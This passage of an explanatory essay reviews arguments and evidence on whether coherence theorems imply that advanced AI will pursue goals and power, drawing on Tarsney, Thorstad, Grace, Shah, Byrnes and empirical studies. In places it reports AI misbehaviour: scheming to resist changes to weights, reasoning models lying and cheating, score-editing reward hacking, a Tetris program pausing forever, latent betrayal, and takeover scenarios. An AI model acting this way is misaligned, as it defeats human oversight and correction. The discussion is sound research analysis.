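### When power is predictable

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He wanted to assume less about the environment than the model with regions does, and less about the agent's goals than theorems built on a sum of rewards do. His random agent maximises expected utility. Every relabelling of its utilities is equally likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the chance that it values all outcomes equally is zero. Tarsney justifies the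 last condition by saying that a system with a uniform utility function has, in effect, no final goals and doesn't seem to be an agent. His model therefore excludes the twitching robot if the only utility function that fits it makes it indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries that an agent could get from them. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one that no mixture of the others can match, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries also surrounds the smaller one, so that the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent will almost certainly choose the larger set and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. With some idealisation, survival meets the first condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get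 the same results as if it were dead. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Few real choices are like this, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can give any one a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

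| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The position a random agent prefers therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we can't infer that from not knowing the agent's goals.

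The problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of getting absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, whatever it wants. By continuity, near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects a very good result or would have to give up a lot to get it. If future AI systems have many powerful competitors and seeking power is risky, Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less about them.

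If the outcomes are only the robot's sequences of moves, an agent controlling the motors could produce any of the eight sequences for certain. The robot therefore already has absolute power and would have no use for more.

An agent's power can also grow without anyone else's shrinking. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will tend to disempower others, and they only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

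### Counting sheep

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks an argument for catastrophe must show much more than a tendency to keep options open: that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

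He argues that the theorems shift the premise. If someone says people could turn off an AI that was trying to take over, a good answer is that the AI would resist. But this doesn't show that the AI would try to take over. As Turner and colleagues define seeking power, an agent could do it to put itself in the best position to save whales.

In one objection, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep forever. Suppose the left side of the fork now leads to ten such states, while the right side still leads to three. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent goes left with probability 10/13, or about 77%. If the theorem is a reliable guide to AI behaviour, people could make most agents harmless by adding enough states to Dreamland.

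Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise the ten states as much the same and value them similarly. If so, the number of states isn't a good guide to the agent's behaviour. A defender of the theorems could group similar states before counting them, but coherence doesn't determine which states count as similar, which is the same problem that arose with Maurice's holidays.

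### Whether any distribution is justified

Counting relabelled utility functions predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent could easily have had a different one. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a utility function that favours robbery, but he doubts he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most relabellings favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

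Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that giving every member of an orbit equal weight is appropriate when no other information is available, but that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to choose one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need to argue for this difficulty, because a theorem that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

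How much judgement they need depends on how their influence works. Suppose training makes each utility function that ranks the off state first ten times as likely, relative to the others. At the original fork, the weights become 60 to 18, and the machine goes left with a probability of about 77%. With 999 states on the right, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that it goes right. But if training teaches the machine to prefer the off state to anything that harms people, adding more harmful states doesn't change its choice. Thorstad expects machines to learn values more in this second way, with one lesson covering many cases.

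Thorstad supports this partly by citing the moral understanding of language models. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible should give everyone tumours for research, GPT-4o said no and gave sensible reasons. Its answer in a conversation is evidence that a model can recognise a harmful plan, but weak evidence of what the same model would do while pursuing a goal. Thorstad's case for rejecting equal weights is stronger than his case for which values training will produce.

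A simplicity prior would also break the symmetry, because some outcomes take fewer bits to describe than others. Neither that prior nor equal weighting follows from the VNM axioms. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random, and Gallow calls for empirical work on whether future systems will have desires and which ones are likely. Gallow assumes that Sia has desires, and Tarsney gives indifference a probability of zero, so neither model is evidence that a superintelligence will want something.

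## Self-correction, training and competition as sources of goals

A superintelligence might get goals from its history even if logic doesn't give it any. Grace points out that coherence arguments can't change an irrational agent by themselves. They matter only if someone or something responds to the losses they describe, which she thinks could happen in three ways. The agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its makers, or a selection process such as training, might favour consistent agents. Or consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones.

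Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone cannot rule out any behaviour. But Grace argues that coherence still bears on what we should expect to see, because pressure towards it could make some behaviour common and other behaviour very rare.

### Agents that reform themselves

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could excuse this by supposing that the program wanted this series of purchases, or didn't want to end the conversation with the seller. But if the program actually wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in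 each comparison, its preference for money gives it a reason to change how it decides.

Grace compares two parked cars to show how internal conflict can matter even when behaviour looks the same. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. The couple in the second can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. The second car is more likely to drive off eventually.

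An agent that tried to remove its internal conflicts could in principle become a perfectly consistent twitcher. Grace thinks this unlikely, because the agent will probably still resemble its former self. In her example, an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it is also indifferent to selling at any price in that range, it can buy at 15, sell at 10 and lose five blue balls each time. She expects it to settle on a price of about 12. She thinks it much less likely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin or make one exact sequence of trades.

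Grace also expects reform to reduce waste. If one chief executive expands a company into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the core business, the company achieves less than it would under either of them alone. An agent that stops working against itself likewise makes more progress in some direction, so she offers the plausible hypothesis that reform usually strengthens the goals an agent already has. Whether it does depends on what the agent's preferences are about. AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. But an agent whose conflicting urges all concerned its own movements could become more consistent without caring any more about the world.

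In her discussion with Shah, Grace distinguished between weak and strong goals. An agent with weak goals might twitch from flickering, conflicting urges towards different outcomes, while an agent with strong goals systematically brings some outcome about. She had always taken coherence arguments to explain how weak goals become strong. Shah replied that this argument made sense, and that he had been attacking the step from intelligence to weak goals. They agreed that the pressure towards stronger goals probably disappears when an agent has no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is otherwise. It might be substantial as soon as an agent has slight preferences, or weak until the agent is already very close to pursuing its goals single-mindedly. The summary AI Impacts published afterwards likewise claims only that there is some pressure once an agent is minimally goal-directed.

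Human history suggests that the pressure to become consistent can be weak. People still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace is cautious about applying this to machines, because how hard it is to reform depends on how an agent works, and because some apparent inconsistency, such as hypocrisy, may benefit social animals. A commenter on her post suggested that an agent that keeps losing money to one kind of pump might adopt a simple fix. For example, the fruit trader could refuse to take back any fruit it had given up. It would then lose at most two pennies and could keep its cyclic preferences.

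### Whether an incoherent agent wants to reform

Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It starts with four apples, sells two of them for $2 each, and spends the $4 on four apples at $1 each. It was indifferent to every trade and now has six apples. If indifference carries over from one trade to the next, the agent must be indifferent between four apples and six.

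The problem spreads to other goods. If the agent also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at the apple's higher price and two at its lower price. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent with one inconsistent valuation may end up implicitly indifferent between many things, including becoming more or less coherent.

Money pumps are supposed to show an agent with inconsistent preferences that it is losing pennies it wants. But the agent also wanted every swap that cost it a penny, and Grace asks why the pennies should count as a reason to change if the swaps don't count as a reason to continue. She notes that people with slightly inconsistent preferences don't think everything is equally good, and that they seem to become more consistent over time. She wanted an explanation that would also apply to alien machine minds.

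One answer is that an agent may not be equally able to change all its preferences. If the gym program can rewrite its rules for buying things but not its preference for saving money, it will probably rewrite the rules. If it can rewrite only its preference for saving money, it could become consistent by dropping that preference. So an agent may well have a reason to make its preferences consistent, but which preferences it ends up with depends on its design, as Grace acknowledges in a footnote.

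A commenter on Shah's post suggested that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to eliminate the rest of its behaviour. Shah thought this seemed right but said that proving it would require an assumption about the rest of the AI. In the gym program, for instance, the money-saving part can take over only if nothing else controls the buying rules.

### What the makers want

An agent's makers can put pressure on it even if it is perfectly consistent. Grace describes an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. Its owner refuses to buy one for $13, and the AI then pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The owner has a good reason to change the AI, even though the AI has no reason to change itself. Grace thinks this kind of pressure probably applies even to systems that have no preferences, since people can be dissatisfied with a machine that wants nothing. But the pressure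 is towards doing what the makers want, which may not require the machine to have goals of its own. For example, makers who are dissatisfied with a thermostat can improve its switching rule without giving it goals.

In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), his follow-up to *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah discussed whether people would go further. People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural for them to build systems that pursue goals. Shah argued that, strictly, this shows only that the person and the machine together should pursue a goal. If the machine is much more capable, though, the person will do best to leave most decisions to it. Even then, the person might give it a new task each day, and it might never plan beyond that day.

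Another economic reason to build goal-directed systems is that people want machines that outperform them. A system that imitates people will tend to do about as well as they do, while one that searches for ways to achieve a goal can find strategies nobody has thought of. Shah gave little weight to the fact that humans, the only generally intelligent agents we know of, pursue goals, because it is a sample of one.

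About a year later, Shah said he had become more confident that powerful AI systems would be goal-directed. When he wrote his original posts, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks could lead to general intelligence by itself. He now thought it had a better chance of doing so, and that it was likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. His view changed because of how he thought AI might be developed, not because of what rationality requires. If developers had found another way to build general intelligence, the same coherence theorems would hold, but Shah would have had less reason to expect goals.

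### Training that grades outcomes

In 2026 a critic, whom other commenters identify as Yudkowsky, wrote under Shah's post that it completely misses how the argument works. He argued that in almost any environment that grades an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles score worse. Natural selection works similarly on organisms, which is why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked desires. An AI might have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but he argued that reinforcement learning would eliminate such a preference.

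As a practical example, he cited a case in which AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that systems with strange preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do it.

The reply, apparently by Byrnes, is that the argument still needs a separate reason to think the agent cares about outcomes. An agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random, and a very competent agent with that desire would not be dangerous in the same way. Byrnes agreed that training can supply the reason. Developers already train AI systems to care about outcomes, especially when they reward a system for solving problems whose answers a program can check. He called this a totally valid argument for the premise that the agent cares about outcomes, but denied that it makes the premise unnecessary.

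Another commenter objected that "coherence arguments" is the best name available for a wide class of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training. If the term covers all of these, Shah's title is either false or too obvious to be worth stating. Byrnes replied that in his comment Yudkowsky was predicting that developers will go on training AI on long tasks and grading the results, and was also making a theorem-like claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will come to act like utility maximisers. Byrnes thought people had always used "coherence arguments" for the theorem-like kind of claim, and that a forecast about AI companies was quite different.

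Byrnes is right about the structure of the argument, whatever it is called. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect goals in a machine trained by grading outcomes, but that reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence that arose another way. His comment also moves the debate to what this kind of training produces, which people can investigate.

Byrnes mentions other reasons why powerful AIs might care only about outcomes. Developers might race each other and cut corners, careless people might build dangerous systems, or current methods might somehow favour such agents. He says that each of these has counterarguments. He thinks we should have a very strong default expectation that powerful future AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the lack of an airtight proof leaves open the possibility of an AI that also cares about other things, which he considers important for anyone trying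 to design a safe one.

### What reward can distinguish

Suppose developers train an agent in a market where every swap of fruit costs a penny. The agent starts each round with ten pennies, can make up to ten swaps, and gets one point for each penny left at the end. An agent that keeps trading in circles scores 0, while one that refuses every swap scores 10. Training will make circular trading rarer, as Yudkowsky says. But several kinds of agent refuse every swap, and they all get the same reward.

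| What drives the agent | In training, every swap costs a penny | Later, a swap pays a penny | Later, the agent could edit its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants pennies | Refuses | Accepts | Leaves the score alone |
| It wants a high score | Refuses | Accepts if that raises its score | Edits the score |
| It follows the rule "refuse every swap" | Refuses | Refuses | Leaves the score alone |

An agent that most prefers histories in which it refuses every swap would also score 10. Training has therefore removed the preference for going round in circles, but it leaves any preferences over histories that don't reduce the agent's reward in the situations it meets.

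More varied training would narrow the possibilities. If some swaps in training paid a penny, an agent that refuses every swap would miss points, and training would change it. If developers kept adding situations, a short goal would have an advantage over an ever longer list of rules. But an agent that wants pennies and one that wants a high score will behave alike as long as pennies determine the score.

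The same ambiguity appears in real systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent was still good at dodging obstacles, but reward had not determined whether it would head for the coin or for the end of the level.

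Training may also leave an agent with habits that never combine into one goal. In the discussion of *Contra strong coherence*, its author contrasts maximising the expected value of a simple utility function with following heuristics that past rewards instilled and particular contexts trigger. The author thinks the two lead to quite different predictions, especially in extreme situations, and hesitates to call human behaviour "goal-directed".

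One commenter elsewhere gave the example of a capable programming agent asked to write software. It might recognise that taking over the world would, in theory, raise its chances of finishing, but training could have shaped its thinking so thoroughly that it still thinks about code when someone asks for code. This seems a reasonable description of an agent that has only done short programming tasks. Longer, more open-ended tasks would reward it for noticing more indirect ways to succeed.

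### Imitation and reward in language models

Current language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, so it isn't obvious that reward is the main influence on them. Byrnes makes this point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), using numbers he describes as partly made up. In his example, a network with random weights has one chance in 10^50 of producing a difficult mathematical proof when asked. Learning to predict text raises the probability to 0.1%, training on people's ratings raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%.

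Prediction contributes about 156 bits and the two later stages together about 8, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. Byrnes concludes that a current model produces a skilful answer mainly because a person would write something like it in similar circumstances. He contrasts this with a future AI that learns entirely from reward, whose skilful actions would be parts of plans it wants to carry out.

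He also explains why rewarding good behaviour may not reveal a model's aims. He sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: friendly behaviour that will stay friendly, friendly behaviour that will turn into betrayal if an opportunity arises, and behaviour that is rude or incoherent. Suppose these start at 60%, 3% and 37%, and raters reward friendliness until nothing rude or incoherent is left. The first two kinds then make up about 95% and 5% of the model's behaviour, but their ratio is still 20 to 1 because raters can't tell them apart.

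Byrnes expects training on checkable problems to change this ratio, because it rewards success by whatever means the model finds. He cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He also recalls an older program, graded on an outcome, that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Better-designed tests would remove some opportunities to cheat, but Byrnes doesn't know whether they could remove them all.

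*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends the argument to systems that keep learning for a very long time. It describes a sealed box of AI systems that is opened much later, after they have made progress comparable to centuries of human civilisation. As the systems learned, the influence of the original human text would fade until everything came from whatever process selected ideas and behaviour for their consequences. The paper argues that such a box must either start with agents that ruthlessly pursue outcomes or create them along the way, unless language models can't do this kind of work at all. Human civilisation is some evidence against this, since people made that progress while caring about many things besides outcomes.

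Goals could also come from what developers teach a model to value. In a comment on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* (2024), Byrnes discusses why language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which implicitly teaches them to prefer staying that way. A preference about the future gives a model a reason to protect its values unless other preferences override it. The post itself considers another possibility, that language models imitate stories and predictions about AI that behaves this way, in which case people who expect machines to maximise utility may be helping to make it happen.

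### Competition inside and between agents

Many of these agents would care about both future outcomes and other things. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes the Internal Competition Argument, which holds that when such an agent reflects on itself, its preferences about future outcomes, however weak at first, will drive out the others. One commenter found this the closest of the arguments described there to something they believed.

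Byrnes has long been sceptical of this, because an agent that cares about something usually has a reason to keep caring about it, whether or not it concerns the future. For example, an AI might want paperclips and also want humans to remain in control. Deleting its concern for human control might gain it 10 points in extra paperclips. But the AI judges the plan by its current preferences, and it will reject the plan if it would lose 50 points from the loss of human control. Someone he spoke to suggested that virtue and obedience are easier to rationalise away because they are vaguer than the state of the distant future, but this didn't persuade him either.

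Byrnes is more worried about competition between agents. All else being equal, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. Byrnes considers this self-evident because he measures success in competition by how much an agent affects the distant future. The post's author was less sure. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, since they would need less supervision. It would have a large effect on the future, but would also fill it with minds unlike itself.

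In the comments on Shah's post, Byrnes imagined a similar case in which a class of teenagers run a pretend stock market, don't care about the pretend money, and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers. He expected them to pass up easy profits. Another commenter replied that these players would soon run out of money, and that players who happened to follow coherent procedures would come to dominate the market.

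The reply describes how competition can produce goal-like behaviour where there was none. A player who accidentally buys low and sells high gets richer and so gains more influence on prices, whether or not they want the money. Natural selection works in much the same way. This effect requires players to differ and to keep what they gain. If the teacher resets everyone's money each morning, an accidental advantage lasts only a day. Even without resets, competition favours players who hold on to money, and they need not care about anything after the game.

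Competition may also fail to remove some kinds of incoherence. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character J argues that systems that control valuable resources tend, for obvious competitive reasons, not to let others pump those resources out of them. J sees no equally compelling reason for them to avoid preferences that depend on the path they have taken, as a market's do. N, the other character, replies that path-dependent preferences can make an agent pass up gains, and expects AI powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger not to pass up free gains. This claim concerns very capable agents, and many less capable ones could survive despite missing some gains.

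An economy seems to grow more powerful without maximising expected utility. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, borrowing an idea from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, notes that economies violate the independence axiom. Suppose there is a chance of a flood, and the people who fear it most spend money preparing for it. If the flood doesn't come, they are poorer and have less influence on what the economy produces. So the possibility of a flood has changed the economy's effective preferences even when there isn't one. The paper offers this only as a possible example, because nobody has shown mathematically how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders.

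### Measuring how consistent AI models are

Researchers have tested whether language models make consistent choices, and the results bear on Grace's prediction that systems become more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In one, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, spend money from a series of budgets. They found that its choices mostly, but not perfectly, satisfied the axioms of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether purchases fit a utility function.

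For example, suppose a shopper has $10. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the shopper spends $10 when the other basket would have cost $8. The first purchase implies a preference for two apples and four loaves, and the second implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with both goods fits both purchases. Choices can fail such a test because the researchers have decided that only the goods matter and that more is better.

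Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that early language models departed from rational choice more than later ones did. Their tests included puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, so part of the improvement was in reasoning and had little to do with preferences. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly but improve greatly after training on the predictions of a model that applies it. Developers can evidently make a system's beliefs more consistent without giving it goals.

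The most direct evidence on preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer, varying the order of the options. They then fitted utilities to predict the answers, and the fit was better for larger, more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce one 25% of the time.

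The researchers also asked about lotteries, and in larger models the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the VNM theorem requires. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the trivial utility function can't explain these results, and something in the larger models orders the outcomes.

It is less clear that the models care about those outcomes. Human writing contains fairly consistent opinions about which events are better, and a model that predicts text well could reproduce them. A model also gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences, and it doesn't have to act to bring the outcome about. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking models open-ended questions. The largest chose the outcome with the highest utility about 60% of the time, but this was still a choice of what to write in a single reply.

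The method also forces a model to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album even if it lacks any preference between them. If its answers vary, the fitted utilities will be close together, and the model will look indifferent. To find a preferential gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers changed. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on Thornley's question of whether capable agents will have complete preferences.

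Other work casts doubt on how stable such preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined attempts to measure which cultures' values language models share. It found that the models' expressed preferences varied a great deal with the format of the question, and that their preferences on some topics poorly predicted their preferences on others. A model can answer consistently within one format but differently in another. If rewording a question can reorder a model's preferences, those preferences are unlikely to keep it working towards one outcome across varied circumstances.

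An earlier version of *Revealed Rationality* adds that coherence alone doesn't determine what a model will pursue. It notes that the larger models in *Utility Engineering* largely satisfied the axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when models fail at a task, in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

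incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a model should answer 0. If it answers 3 every time, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average squared error is again 9, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and advanced models they measured. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimising a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they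 learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that size alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently, one pair at a time, and still lose track of what it was doing during a long task. Grace's prediction is about agents that can notice and correct their conflicts, and neither experiment gave the models much opportunity to do that.

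The measure of incoherence also depends on what the researchers take the task to be. If the goal of the model that answers 3 and −3 were to get as close to 0 as possible, its errors would indeed be incoherent. But if its goal were to give any answer at least 3 away from 0, it would have succeeded every time, and its measured incoherence would still be 1.
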